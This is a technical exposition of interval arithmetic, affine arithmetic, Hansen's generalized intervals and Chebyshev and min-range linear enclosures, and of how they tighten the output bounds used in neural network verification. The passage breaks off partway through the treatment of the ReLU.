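# Affine arithmetic, Taylor models and the bounds used in neural network verification

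## Why interval bounds grow too wide

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers. An interval program might store the endpoints [3.0, 3.2] instead of the value 3.1, and each operation returns a new interval that contains every value the exact calculation could produce. Ramon Moore formalised the method in the 1960s, and people have since used it to control rounding error, carry measurement tolerances through a calculation and bound a function over a whole region at once. Its main weakness is that the ranges come out too wide, sometimes extremely so. Affine arithmetic, which João Comba and Jorge Stolfi introduced in 1993, and Taylor models, which Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed from 1996, both address this by recording how the quantities in a calculation depend on one another.

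Interval bounds also grow too wide in neural network verification, a much younger field. A verifier tries to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably for every input in some region, usually by bounding the network's output. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) lists the current ways of getting such bounds: plain intervals, linear lower and upper bounding functions, sets such as zonotopes (a kind of centrally symmetric polytope), and Taylor models, which are tighter but take more computation. Intervals and Taylor models are decades older than the verifiers.

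### Computing with ranges

In interval arithmetic, the sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. The difference is [a − d, b − c], since the smallest result comes from subtracting the largest second number from the smallest first number. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, give the example of x in [2, 4] and y in [−3, 2], where x + y lies in [−1, 6] and xy in [−12, 8]. For an increasing function such as the exponential, the bounds are its values at the two endpoints. Computers have to round the endpoints, so the program rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up.

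A bound is *sound* if it contains every value the computation can take. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because the range from minus infinity to infinity is a sound bound on anything. It is harder to keep a sound bound narrow. Each single operation above gives the exact range if x and y vary independently, and the excess width appears when operations are applied one after another.

### The dependency problem

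If x lies in [2, 5], the interval rule for subtraction gives x − x the range [2 − 5, 5 − 2] = [−3, 3], though the answer is always 0. The rule uses only the endpoints, so it gives the same range as it would for the difference of two unrelated quantities that each lie in [2, 5].

Comba and Stolfi (1993), in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, give a more typical example than x − x, the product x(10 − x) for x in [4, 6]. The factor 10 − x also has the range [4, 6], so the product rule returns [16, 36], which is 20 times as wide as the true range, [24, 25]. The product could reach 36 only if both factors were 6, but they always add up to 10. This kind of overestimation is called the *dependency problem*, and it arises because interval arithmetic treats repeated or related quantities as independent.

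Narrowing the input reduces the excess width in absolute terms, but not necessarily in proportion to the true range. Stolfi and de Figueiredo evaluate the same formula, x(10 − x), on [3, 5], where interval arithmetic gives [15, 35], five times as wide as the true range of [21, 25]. On [3.9, 4.1] it gives [23.01, 25.01], which is again five times as wide as the true range, [23.79, 24.19]. The ratio stays at five because the two occurrences of x push the product in opposite directions, with slopes 10 − x and −x. Interval arithmetic adds the sizes of these slopes and gets 10, while the true slope is 10 − 2x, which equals 2 at x = 4. Near x = 5 the true slope approaches zero, and narrowing the input makes the ratio worse. On [4.9, 5.1] the interval result has width 2, while the true range has width 0.01.

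In a long calculation, the overestimation factors of successive steps tend to multiply. Comba and Stolfi show this "error explosion" with the function g(x) = √(x² − x + 1/2) / √(x² + 1/2). When g is applied repeatedly to any starting number, the results quickly converge to about 0.559, but when its interval version is applied repeatedly to a range of starting numbers, the resulting ranges diverge.

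### The wrapping effect

Interval bounds can together enclose too much even when each one is exact. For example, rotating the square of points whose coordinates x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1] by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (x1 − x2)/√2 and (x1 + x2)/√2. Neither formula repeats a variable, so interval arithmetic finds the exact range of each, [−√2, √2]. But a pair of ranges describes a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the rotated square leaves four empty triangles inside that box. Even the smallest such box is wider than the original square by a factor of √2, a problem that Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, attribute to the box's lack of orientation.

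The factor of √2 compounds because each step takes the whole box as its input, including the corners that contain no points of the true set. After a second rotation by 45 degrees, the true set is again an upright square of half-width 1, but the computed box has half-width 2. After eight rotations, the square is back where it began and the box is 16 times too wide. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*, and *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses the same rotation to show that it can be exponential.

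*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) studies a small digital filter in which each new value is 1.8 times the last one, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a small bounded input. Run with ordinary numbers, the filter settles near 14. Run with intervals, it produces a range whose width after 500 steps is about 4 · 10¹⁷⁰. Interval widths add even when the values are subtracted, so each new width is at least 1.8 times the last width plus 0.9 times the one before. In matrix terms, each step multiplies the values by a matrix A and the widths by |A|, the same matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. In the long run, multiplying a vector by A scales its length by about 0.95 per step, while multiplying by |A| scales it by about 2.2.

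Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, counts wrapping as a special form of dependence, and he is right in the sense that two rotations written out as one formula would contain each input twice. But wrapping and other forms of dependence have different remedies. If x(10 − x) is rewritten as 25 − (x − 5)², x appears only once, and interval arithmetic returns exactly [24, 25]. Rewriting a single rotation cannot help, because its two ranges are already exact. To reduce wrapping, we have to change the shape of the set passed from one step to the next.

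### What a network verifier has to prove

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of simple steps of this kind. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and then applies an activation function to every entry. The most common activation function is the *ReLU*, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A verifier tries to determine whether a stated property of a network's output holds for every input in a given region, usually a box. For example, the region might be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and the property might be that the network puts them all in the same class. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the field's annual competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network,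 a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The verifier can answer that the property holds, answer that it fails, or give no verdict. If it answers that the property fails, it must supply an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points, no verdict earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Many properties checked in neural network verification require that some linear expression in the outputs never exceed zero. A sound upper bound at or below zero proves the property, but a bound above zero is inconclusive, because either the expression can exceed zero or the bound is too loose. Loose bounds therefore never cause a verifier to prove a false property, but they can prevent it from proving a true one, which it must then leave undecided unless it has another method.

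Of the methods that give sound bounds, *interval bound propagation* (IBP) takes the least computation. It applies interval arithmetic to the network layer by layer. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues write each box as vectors of centres μ and radii r. An affine layer turns these into Wμ + b and |W|r. Because the ReLU never decreases, applying it to the two endpoints of each interval gives the output interval. A full pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice. |W| plays the same role here as |A| in Revol's filter.

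Intervals lose nothing at a ReLU whose input range lies wholly at or above zero, where the output equals the input, or wholly at or below zero, where the output is 0. In both cases, as *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) points out, the ReLU acts as an affine map. Only an *unstable* ReLU, whose input may be negative or positive on the region under study, has no exact linear form there. For an input range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, IBP returns the correct output range, [0, u]. However, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), it drops the relation between input and output, admitting the full rectangle around the bent line on which the possible pairs lie.

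### A network with two ReLUs

A very small network is enough to show the loss. Let x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and let

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2).

Interval arithmetic gives both z1 and z2 the range [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable. Each ReLU's output then lies in [0, 2], and y has the range [0, 4].

The exact range is [0, 2]. If z1 and z2 are both positive, then y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y is 0. An output of 4 would need z1 = 2 and z2 = 2 together, but z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and z2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that IBP may admit values that are feasible for each neuron alone but that the network can never produce jointly.

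The first layer is the 45-degree rotation again, enlarged by √2 and with one axis flipped. The true pairs (z1, z2) fill the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which covers half the area of the square that the intervals describe, and the point (2, 2) lies in one of the empty corners. The output y stays well below 3 for every input, but IBP alone cannot prove that y ≤ 3.

### Growth with width and depth

The problem is worse with more than two inputs. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyzes wide layers whose weight matrix is a random orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Such a map preserves lengths, so the true set never grows. Each row of the matrix is a random vector of length 1. If the input intervals have radius 1, interval arithmetic gives each output a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values in its row.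 For a layer of width n, this sum averages about √(2n/π). The largest possible sum is √n, which the 45-degree rotation reaches when n = 2, so in high dimensions a typical rotation is nearly as bad as the worst one.

For n = 100 the formula gives √(200/π), or about 8. A single layer involves no error yet, since the smallest box around the rotated cube really is about 8 times as wide as the cube. The smallest box stays about that wide however many rotations follow, whereas IBP multiplies by 8 at every layer:

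| Orthogonal layers of width 100 | Half-width of the smallest box | Half-width from IBP | Excess factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 510 | 64 |
| 5 | 8 | 32,000 | 4,000 |

The table covers only random rotations without activation functions, but a similar loss occurs with more realistic weights. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) analysed networks with independent Gaussian weights, which are closer to the way training usually starts. They defined *tightness* as the width of the best possible box divided by the width of the IBP box. For two linear layers with 100 neurons between them, the tightness is about 1/8, the same loss as in the table, and with 500 neurons it is about 1/18. Putting ReLUs between the layers raises it by a factor of only about √2 when the layers are wide.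 For linear layers, the best box is found by multiplying all the weight matrices together and then taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. For two linear layers, the results agree only if, for each input and each output, the contributions along all paths between them have the same sign. The small network breaks this condition because x2 reaches y with a plus sign through z1 and a minus sign through z2.

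As with x(10 − x), shrinking the input region does not improve the ratio here. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) proves this for recurrent sequence models. As the perturbation goes to zero, the margin that IBP loses, divided by the loss that the true sensitivity predicts, tends to a constant of at least 1. The paper presents this as the classical behaviour of interval methods, citing books by Moore (1966) and Neumaier (1990).

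Training that uses interval bounds greatly raises the tightness, while other kinds of training barely raise it. Mao and colleagues measured tightness in the limit of very small input boxes, for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. After adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst perturbations an attack can find, the tightness was 0.001 for perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel, so the IBP box was about a thousand times too wide. After training that minimises the IBP bound itself, the tightness was 0.803, but accuracy on unperturbed images was 63.0%, compared with 81.2% after adversarial training. Retraining also doesn't help someone who must verify an existing network. For such networks, Krukowski and colleagues returned to affine arithmetic, whose affine forms record the uncertainty that two quantities share and so pass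 through any linear layer without wrapping.

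## How affine arithmetic tracks shared uncertainty

An affine form represents an uncertain quantity x as a centre value plus a weighted sum of unknowns:

x = x0 + x1ε1 + x2ε2 + ... + xnεn.

The coefficients x0 to xn are known numbers. Each εi is a *noise symbol*, an unknown in [−1, 1] that stands for one source of uncertainty, such as a measurement tolerance or the error of an earlier approximation. That source can change x by at most |xi|. Two quantities that depend on the same source contain the same symbol, which records a shared dependence that a pair of intervals omits.

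Converting the interval [4, 6] to an affine form gives x = 5 + ε1, where 5 is the midpoint, 1 is the half-width, and ε1 is a symbol that no other form uses yet. The symbol has to be new because an interval contains no information about how x relates to other quantities. Converting an affine form back to an interval gives x0 ± r, where r = |x1| + ... + |xn|. This is the exact range of the form taken by itself, but the conversion discards the symbols, so it should come at the end of a calculation.

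Comba and Stolfi give the example

x = 10 + 2ε1 + ε2 − ε4, y = 20 − 3ε1 + ε3 + 4ε4.

Here x lies in [6, 14] and y in [12, 28]. The symbols ε1 and ε4 appear in both forms with coefficients of opposite sign, so changing either one to raise x lowers y. x reaches 14 only when ε1 and ε2 are 1 and ε4 is −1, and y then lies in [12, 14].

Interval arithmetic guarantees only that each true value lies in its own interval. Affine forms carry a stronger guarantee, which Stolfi and de Figueiredo call the fundamental invariant of affine arithmetic. Between any two operations, there is a single assignment of values in [−1, 1] to all the noise symbols that makes every affine form equal to the true value of its quantity. The assignment is unknown, but it is the same for x and y. Every rule of affine arithmetic has to preserve the invariant.

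### Linear operations are exact

Adding two affine forms means adding their centre values and the coefficients of each symbol. Subtraction and multiplication by a constant work the same way. If the invariant's assignment gives the true values of x and y, it also gives the true value of αx + βy + ζ. Apart from rounding error, these operations add no new symbol and lose no information. For example, if x = 5 + ε1, then 10 − x = 5 − ε1 and x − x = (5 − 5) + (1 − 1)ε1 = 0. Identities such as (x + y) − x = y and 3x − x = 2x also hold, but fail in interval arithmetic.

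Wrapping disappears for the same reason. The rotating square from the previous section starts as the pair (ε1, ε2). One rotation by 45 degrees turns it into ((ε1 − ε2)/√2, (ε1 + ε2)/√2). A second rotation gives (−ε2, ε1), which is an upright square of half-width 1 again. After eight rotations the pair is back at (ε1, ε2), with no excess width.

Rump and Kashiwagi run a similar iteration that also shrinks the set. Each step replaces (x1, x2) by (x1/2 + x2, −x1/2 + x2/2), starting from the square in which both coordinates lie in [−1, 1]. In affine arithmetic the set rotates and shrinks, and after the seven steps they plot, its coordinates have half-widths of about 0.54 and 0.44. Interval arithmetic would give half-widths of 4.5 and 3.2 after the same seven steps, and its box would keep growing.

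### Why the joint range is a zonotope

In affine form, the first layer of the small network in the previous section gives z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2. If ε2 stays at 0 and ε1 varies, the point (z1, z2) moves along the segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Varying ε2 slides this segment back and forth in the direction (1, −1), and it sweeps out exactly the diamond of pairs that the layer can produce.

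Each additional symbol sweeps the shape built so far along a segment whose direction comes from the symbol's coefficients in the two forms. In Comba and Stolfi's example, the four segments have directions (2, −3), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 4), and produce an octagon centred on (10, 20). Its area is 64, half that of the rectangle [6, 14] × [12, 28]. In general, n symbols give a polygon with at most 2n sides, which is symmetric about its centre because flipping the sign of every symbol moves each point to the opposite side of the centre.

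The possible joint values of m forms in n symbols make up a *zonotope*, which is the image of the n-dimensional cube of symbol values under a linear map plus a shift. Even with three forms, the number of corners can grow with the square of n, but a program never has to list them because the table of coefficients describes the set completely.

In their 1993 paper, the inventors of affine arithmetic already described the set of joint values as a centrally symmetric convex polytope and a parallel projection of a hypercube, but they did not use the word "zonotope". De Figueiredo and Stolfi used it in their 2002 conference slides, *Affine Arithmetic*, which mention Kühn's 1998 work on zonotope enclosures and add "AA is zonotope arithmetic!" They used the word again in their 2003 introduction. A network verifier that propagates a zonotope through a linear layer is therefore doing the affine arithmetic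 of the 1990s.

### Multiplication

The product of two affine forms contains products of noise symbols, so it is not an affine form itself. Multiplying out gives

xy = x0y0 + Σ (x0yi + y0xi)εi + Q, where Q = (Σ xiεi)(Σ yiεi).

Affine arithmetic carries the linear terms before Q into the result unchanged and replaces the quadratic remainder Q with a constant plus a multiple of a new noise symbol, εk. If Q always lies in [a, b], the replacement is (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)εk. This preserves the invariant because some value of εk in [−1, 1] gives the actual value of Q without changing the values of the older symbols.

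Adding linear terms can't improve on the best constant approximation of Q. Reversing the sign of every symbol leaves Q unchanged, so if a constant plus some linear terms is within e of Q everywhere, the same constant minus those terms is too. The average of these two approximations is the constant alone, so it is also within e of Q everywhere.

The quickest way to bound Q is to bound its two factors separately. If u is the sum of the |xi| and v is the sum of the |yi|, then Q lies in [−uv, uv], so a single new term, uv·εk, can replace it.

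For x(10 − x) on [4, 6], the factors are 5 + ε1 and 5 − ε1. The linear terms cancel and the product is 25 − ε1². The quick rule has u = v = 1, so it gives 25 + ε2, or [24, 26]. Since −ε1² lies in [−1, 0], exact bounding gives 24.5 + 0.5ε2, or [24, 25], the true range.

The same calculation on other inputs shows how the error behaves as they narrow:

| Range of x | True range of x(10 − x) | Interval arithmetic | Affine arithmetic, quick rule |
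| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [3, 5] | [21, 25] | [15, 35] | [21, 27] |
| [3.9, 4.1] | [23.79, 24.19] | [23.01, 25.01] | [23.79, 24.21] |
| [4, 6] | [24, 25] | [16, 36] | [24, 26] |
| [4.9, 5.1] | [24.99, 25] | [24.01, 26.01] | [24.99, 25.01] |

Narrowing the input around x = 4 did not improve the interval ratio, but making it ten times narrower reduces the affine result from 1.5 to 1.05 times the true width. The only affine error is uv, a product of two radii, so it falls by a factor of 100 while the true range narrows by a factor of 10. Around x = 5, where the function has its maximum, the true range also shrinks with the square of the input width. The quick rule therefore always gives twice the true width there, whereas the interval ratio gets worse as the input narrows.

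Comba and Stolfi's own worked example has three uncertain inputs. They evaluate (10 + x + r)(10 − x + s) for x in [−2, 2] and for r and s in [−1, 1]. The factors are 10 + 2ε1 + ε2 and 10 − 2ε1 + ε3, so ε1 drops out of the linear part of the product, and with u = v = 3 the quick rule gives

100 + 10ε2 + 10ε3 + 9ε4,

which has the range [71, 129]. Interval arithmetic multiplies [7, 13] by itself and gets [49, 169]. The paper gives the true range as [71, 121], but the lower end should be 77. Both factors are positive, so the product is smallest when r = s = −1, where it equals 81 − x², and that is never below 77. The affine result is thus about 1.3 times as wide as the true range and the interval result about 2.7 times.

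The quick rule can be loose. For example, (ε1 + ε2)(ε1 − ε2) = ε1² − ε2² lies in [−1, 1], but the quick rule gives [−4, 4]. This is four times the exact width of Q, whereas Comba and Stolfi put the worst case at twice. Rump and Kashiwagi list several tighter rules, including one that gives [−1, 1] here by collecting like terms before taking absolute values and treating squares with positive and negative coefficients separately. They still found the overall benefit limited. The quick rule is already exact if the two factors share no symbols, and when the centre values are large compared with the radii, most of the width comes from the linear terms.

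### What the new symbol leaves out

The new symbol stands for a quantity that depends entirely on the old ones, but affine arithmetic does not record that dependence. Later operations therefore treat the symbol as independent of the others.

This is where the lower bound of 71 in Comba and Stolfi's example comes from. Their leftover Q has the exact range [−9, 1], which gives the form 96 + 10ε2 + 10ε3 + 5ε4 and the range [71, 121]. To reach 71, the linear terms must contribute −20, which requires ε2 = ε3 = −1, and Q must also be −9. But Q is −9 only when ε2 and ε3 have opposite signs. When both are −1, Q cannot fall below −3, so the lowest possible value is 100 − 20 − 3 = 77. The computed range can therefore be wider than the true range even when each operation is bounded exactly.

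Stolfi and de Figueiredo use the coefficient of the new symbol to measure the information lost. In one of their examples, x = 30 − 4ε1 + 2ε2 and y = 20 + 3ε1 + ε3, and the product is 600 + 10ε1 + 40ε2 + 30ε3 + 24ε4. The total deviation is 104, of which 80 comes from uncertainty in the inputs and 24 from the multiplication itself. Interval arithmetic gives 624 ± 240, which doesn't separate the two sources. The true range is [512, 675]. The paper gives 528 for the lower end, but setting all three input symbols to −1 gives 32 · 16 = 512.

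Affine arithmetic can give wider bounds than interval arithmetic when squaring. For x in [1, 3], multiplying the form 2 + ε1 by itself gives 4 + 4ε1 + ε2, which has the range [−1, 9], while interval arithmetic gives the correct [1, 9]. Rump and Kashiwagi point out that a program that then computes 1/x² stops with a division by zero. Bounding the ε1² term exactly doesn't prevent this, since the resulting form, 4.5 + 4ε1 + 0.5ε2, still has the range [0, 9]. Their remedy, which goes back to a 1997 monograph by de Figueiredo and Stolfi, is to carry an ordinary interval alongside every affine form and use the intersection of the two ranges, which is never wider than the interval result.

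Because each nonlinear operation creates its own symbol, the accuracy of the result also depends on how the program is written. Suppose a program computes x² twice for x = 2 + ε1 and subtracts the results. The first evaluation gives 4 + 4ε1 + ε2 and the second gives 4 + 4ε1 + ε3, so the difference is ε2 − ε3, which has the range [−2, 2]. If the program computes x² once and reuses it, the difference is 0. Comba and Stolfi illustrate this with the quotient (x² + 1)/(x² − 1), which uses x² twice. Evaluating x² a second time is extra work in interval arithmetic, but in affine arithmetic it also makes the result less accurate.

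The same mechanism can cancel part of an approximation error when that error reaches a result by two routes. Comba and Stolfi describe a calculation that divides x by y to get u, takes the square root v of u, and then computes u − v. The division introduces a symbol ε3 for its error. The square root carries ε3 into v and adds a symbol ε4 for its own error. Computing u − v subtracts one multiple of ε3 from another, so part of the division error cancels, whereas interval arithmetic would add the two contributions.

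### What it costs, and what it gains

Suppose a calculation has m operations and its inputs depend on n noise symbols. Each operation adds at most one symbol, so no form has more than n + m symbols, and each operation takes time proportional to the length of its operands. The calculation therefore takes O(m(n + m)) time and space, compared with O(m) time for intervals. With 10 input symbols and 1,000 nonlinear operations, the last form can have 1,010 symbols, and the results of all the operations can have about half a million coefficients in total. In practice, forms are often sparse, and Comba and Stolfi's program stored only the nonzero coefficients, each with the number of its symbol. It kept them sorted so that it could match the terms of two forms quickly.

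Affine arithmetic can give much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic when the same uncertain values recur many times in a calculation. Rump and Kashiwagi used plain Gaussian elimination to solve a random system of 20 linear equations whose matrix entries each had a relative uncertainty of 10⁻⁸. Interval arithmetic enclosed the first unknown in [−202, 210], and affine arithmetic enclosed it in [4.05967, 4.05974]. The median radius was about two million times smaller with affine arithmetic. The affine run took 1.58 seconds and the interval run took 0.07, a difference they attribute largely to the overhead of an interpreted language.

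Ordinary intervals are a weak baseline, though, and Rump and Kashiwagi themselves say that an interval specialist wouldn't normally solve such a system by plain elimination. Neumaier complained in 2002 that people had compared affine arithmetic only with naive interval evaluation. He wanted it compared with centered forms, which bound a function using its value at one point and its slopes over the region. Centered forms also have errors that shrink with the square of the input width, so the quadratic behaviour in the table above isn't unique to affine arithmetic.

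### Hansen's generalized interval arithmetic

Hansen (1975) carried linear terms through a calculation in *A generalized interval arithmetic*, 18 years before affine arithmetic was introduced. He also aimed to reduce the excess width to a second-order effect, and he called his rules for multiplication and division tentative. Comba and Stolfi's 1993 paper does not cite him, but the later introductions to affine arithmetic do.

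He restated the method in *Computing Zeros of Functions Using Generalized Interval Arithmetic* (Hansen, 1993). Each input interval becomes its midpoint plus an unknown ui that ranges over [−si, si], where si is the half-width. Every later quantity then has the form

A0 + A1u1 + ... + Anun,

in which the coefficients Ai are intervals instead of numbers. There are only as many unknowns as there are inputs, and the interval coefficients have to absorb all approximation errors. In a product, Hansen replaces each square ui² by [0, si²] and adds the result to A0. In a mixed term such as u1u2, he replaces one of the two unknowns by its range and keeps the other. For X1 = [0.8, 1] and X2 = [1, 1.2], the exact product is 0.99 + 1.1u1 + 0.9u2 + u1u2. Replacing u2 by [−0.1, 0.1] in the last term turns it into 0.99 + [1, 1.2]u1 + 0.9u2.

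Hansen uses this product to bound (1 + X1X2)/(X1 + X2), whose true range is [0.98, 1]. His arithmetic gives [0.978, 1.012], and ordinary intervals give [0.818, 1.223]. He warns that ordinary intervals may give tighter bounds for other functions or wider inputs.

Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper (2018), in *Implementation of Taylor models in CORA 2018*, call Hansen's model and affine arithmetic "conceptually identical" and treat only one of them. That is fair for the linear dependence on the inputs, but according to *Affine Arithmetic*, a project page from Stolfi's university, UNICAMP, the methods handle approximation errors differently. Hansen's model merges these errors with the input uncertainties, while affine arithmetic gives each error its own symbol, so that it can cancel at a later step.

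For the product z = x(10 − x) on [4, 6], Hansen's rules give a constant part of 25 − [0, 1] = [24, 25] and a linear coefficient of 0. This range is exact, whereas the quick rule of affine arithmetic gives z = 25 + ε2, with the wider range [24, 26]. But Hansen's rules store the error as an ordinary interval, so the dependency problem returns and z − z becomes [24, 25] − [24, 25] = [−1, 1]. In affine arithmetic, z − z is 0 because both copies of z share ε2. Such shared errors arise constantly in calculations where the results of nonlinear steps feed into several later expressions, as the neurons of one layer feed into all those of the next.

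Hansen's design has two advantages over affine arithmetic. First, its interval coefficients can represent an error that vanishes as its input approaches the midpoint. For example, if y = [1, 2]·u with u in [−1, 1], the pairs (u, y) fill two triangles that touch at the origin. This bow-tie shape is not convex, so any zonotope that encloses it must also include points outside it. Second, his forms never have more symbols than there are inputs, however many operations the calculation performs, whereas affine forms gain a symbol at almost every nonlinear step.

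## Linear enclosures for square roots, ReLUs and sigmoids

Square roots, exponentials and the activation functions of neural networks, like products, turn an affine form into something that is no longer affine. For functions of one variable, a single recipe handles them all. To compute z = f(x), where the form of x has the range [a, b], a program does the following:

1. It chooses a straight line αx + ζ.
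2. It finds a number δ such that f(x) is never further than δ from the line on [a, b].
3. It substitutes the affine form of x into αx + ζ and adds δεk, where εk is a new noise symbol.

As with products, the new symbol keeps the result sound, whichever line is chosen. A bad choice only makes δ larger. The slope α determines how much of the dependence on the old symbols remains in z, and δ measures how much is lost.

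The possible pairs (x, z) fill a parallelogram with vertical sides of length 2δ at x = a and x = b, and two other sides of slope α. When α = 0, the parallelogram is a rectangle, and the recipe reduces to interval arithmetic written in affine notation.

A program could choose a separate coefficient for each noise symbol instead of multiplying the whole form of x by one α, but Comba and Stolfi remark that this can't reduce the error. Suppose some affine function of the symbols stays within e of f(x) for all symbol values. Then it does so along the diagonal of the cube from the corner where x is smallest to the opposite corner, where x is largest. On that diagonal the affine function is a straight line in x, so a line in x does at least as well.

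### The line with the smallest error

Comba and Stolfi choose the line that minimizes δ, which is called the *Chebyshev approximation*. It is easy to construct if f is convex or concave on [a, b], meaning that its graph bends only one way. The line then runs halfway between the chord joining the graph's endpoints and the tangent parallel to that chord, and δ is half the vertical gap between the chord and the tangent.

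The error has magnitude δ at three points, with one sign at the two endpoints and the opposite sign at the point of tangency between them. Any other line has a larger maximum error, because reducing the error at both endpoints requires moving the line in the same direction at both ends, which increases the error at the point of tangency.

For the square root, Comba and Stolfi's 1993 paper gives

α = 1/(√a + √b),

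ζ = (√a + √b)/8 + √a√b / (2(√a + √b)),

δ = (√b − √a)² / (8(√a + √b)).

The tangent touches the curve at ((√a + √b)/2)². Stolfi and de Figueiredo give the example x = 1 + 0.75ε1, which has the range [0.25, 1.75]. The formulas then give √x = 0.958 + 0.411ε1 + 0.046ε2. The ε1 term, which comes from the uncertainty in x, still accounts for almost all of the uncertainty in the result.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo state in their 2003 introduction that the Chebyshev choice gives the smallest-area parallelogram that has vertical sides and contains the graph of f on [a, b]. The area is 2δ(b − a), and the input fixes b − a, so the line that minimizes δ also minimizes the area.

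If f is twice differentiable, they also require the error of any acceptable approximation to shrink with the square of the input width. In the square-root example, making the input ten times narrower around x = 1 reduces δ by a factor of about 130, from 0.046 to 0.00035.

### Keeping the output range exact

The linear form with the smallest error doesn't necessarily have the narrowest range. The Chebyshev form above has the range [0.5, 1.416], but the square root of a number in [0.25, 1.75] is never more than 1.323. The curve lies δ below the line at both endpoints, so the lower bound is exact and the upper bound is too high by 2δ.

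The *min-range approximation* makes both bounds exact. For an increasing function, its parallelogram has one corner at the left endpoint of the graph and the opposite corner at the right endpoint. Its sloping sides must not cut through the curve, so the slope can be no larger than the smallest derivative of f on [a, b]. Rump and Kashiwagi give the resulting rule. With p as that smallest derivative,

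ζ = (f(a) + f(b) − p(a + b))/2 and δ = (f(b) − f(a) − p(b − a))/2.

The square root's derivative is smallest at b. The table below compares the possible lines on [0.25, 1.75]. Its last column shows the result if the program then subtracts x/2, which depends on the same symbol.

| Line for √x | Slope | δ | Range of √x | Range of √x − x/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chebyshev | 0.549 | 0.046 | [0.5, 1.416] | [0.375, 0.541] |
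| Min-range | 0.378 | 0.128 | [0.5, 1.323] | [0.192, 0.631] |
| Horizontal (interval arithmetic) | 0 | 0.411 | [0.5, 1.323] | [−0.375, 1.198] |
| True range | | | [0.5, 1.323] | [0.375, 0.5] |

Min-range is better if √x is the final result, and Chebyshev is much better if the calculation continues with a quantity that can cancel against x. The second case is common in long calculations, which is why Chan usually prefers Chebyshev in *Static Analysis for Efficient Affine Arithmetic on GPUs* (2007).

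Chan's example of the opposite case is eˣ on [0, 2]. The Chebyshev form has a δ of 0.758 and a range of [−0.516, 7.389], compared with a true range of [1, 7.389]. These figures correct Chan's printed formulas for the offset and error, which use the right endpoint where they should use the tangent point and would make δ zero. If the next step is a logarithm or a division, the program fails because the computed range includes zero and negative values, which eˣ never takes. The min-range form stays within [1, 7.389], although its δ is 2.19, almost three times as large. Chan adds that min-range is often easier to compute and numerically more stable.

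Rump and Kashiwagi's remedy for squaring, carrying an ordinary interval alongside each affine form, also helps here. It gives the exact range after a single function, whichever line the program uses. This removes much of min-range's advantage, but min-range can still give a tighter range over several steps. For example, *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package*, a page for Rump's MATLAB toolbox INTLAB, evaluates sin(x − x²) for x in [0.5, 0.6]. Min-range gives [0.2377, 0.2475], which is the true range up to outward rounding, and Chebyshev gives [0.2377, 0.2499].

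Min-range gives the tighter result here because its slope for x² happens to equal the slope of x. The smallest derivative of x² on this interval is 1, at x = 0.5, so min-range replaces x² by x − 0.245 ± 0.005. Subtracting this from x cancels the x terms and leaves [0.24, 0.25], the exact range of x − x². The Chebyshev line for x² has a smaller error, 0.00125, but its slope is 1.1, so the subtraction leaves a −0.1x term and gives the wider range [0.24, 0.2525].

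Other examples favour Chebyshev. Rump and Kashiwagi expand (x − 3)⁸ into powers of x and evaluate it for x within 0.0001 of 4, where the true values lie between 0.999 and 1.001. Interval arithmetic gives [−658, 660], min-range [0.9445, 1.0627] and Chebyshev [0.9779, 1.0257]. On another test function, which combines a logarithm, a cosine, an arctangent and a hyperbolic cosine on [0, 1], the Chebyshev mode narrows the interval result from [−0.79, 2.54] to [0.29, 1.70], which proves that the function has no root there. The min-range mode does not improve on the interval result. Rump and Kashiwagi conclude that neither mode is better in general.

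Min-range has a more basic limitation with functions that both rise and fall on the input interval. Only a horizontal line keeps their output range exact, and using it removes all dependence on the old symbols. The same problem occurs with functions that are flat on part of the interval, such as the ReLU.

### The ReLU

Only an unstable ReLU, whose input range [l, u] has l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. Its graph is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises in a straight line to (u, u). The function is convex, so the Chebyshev construction applies even though the ReLU has no derivative at 0.

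The chord from (l, 0) to (u, u) has slope

λ = u/(u − l)

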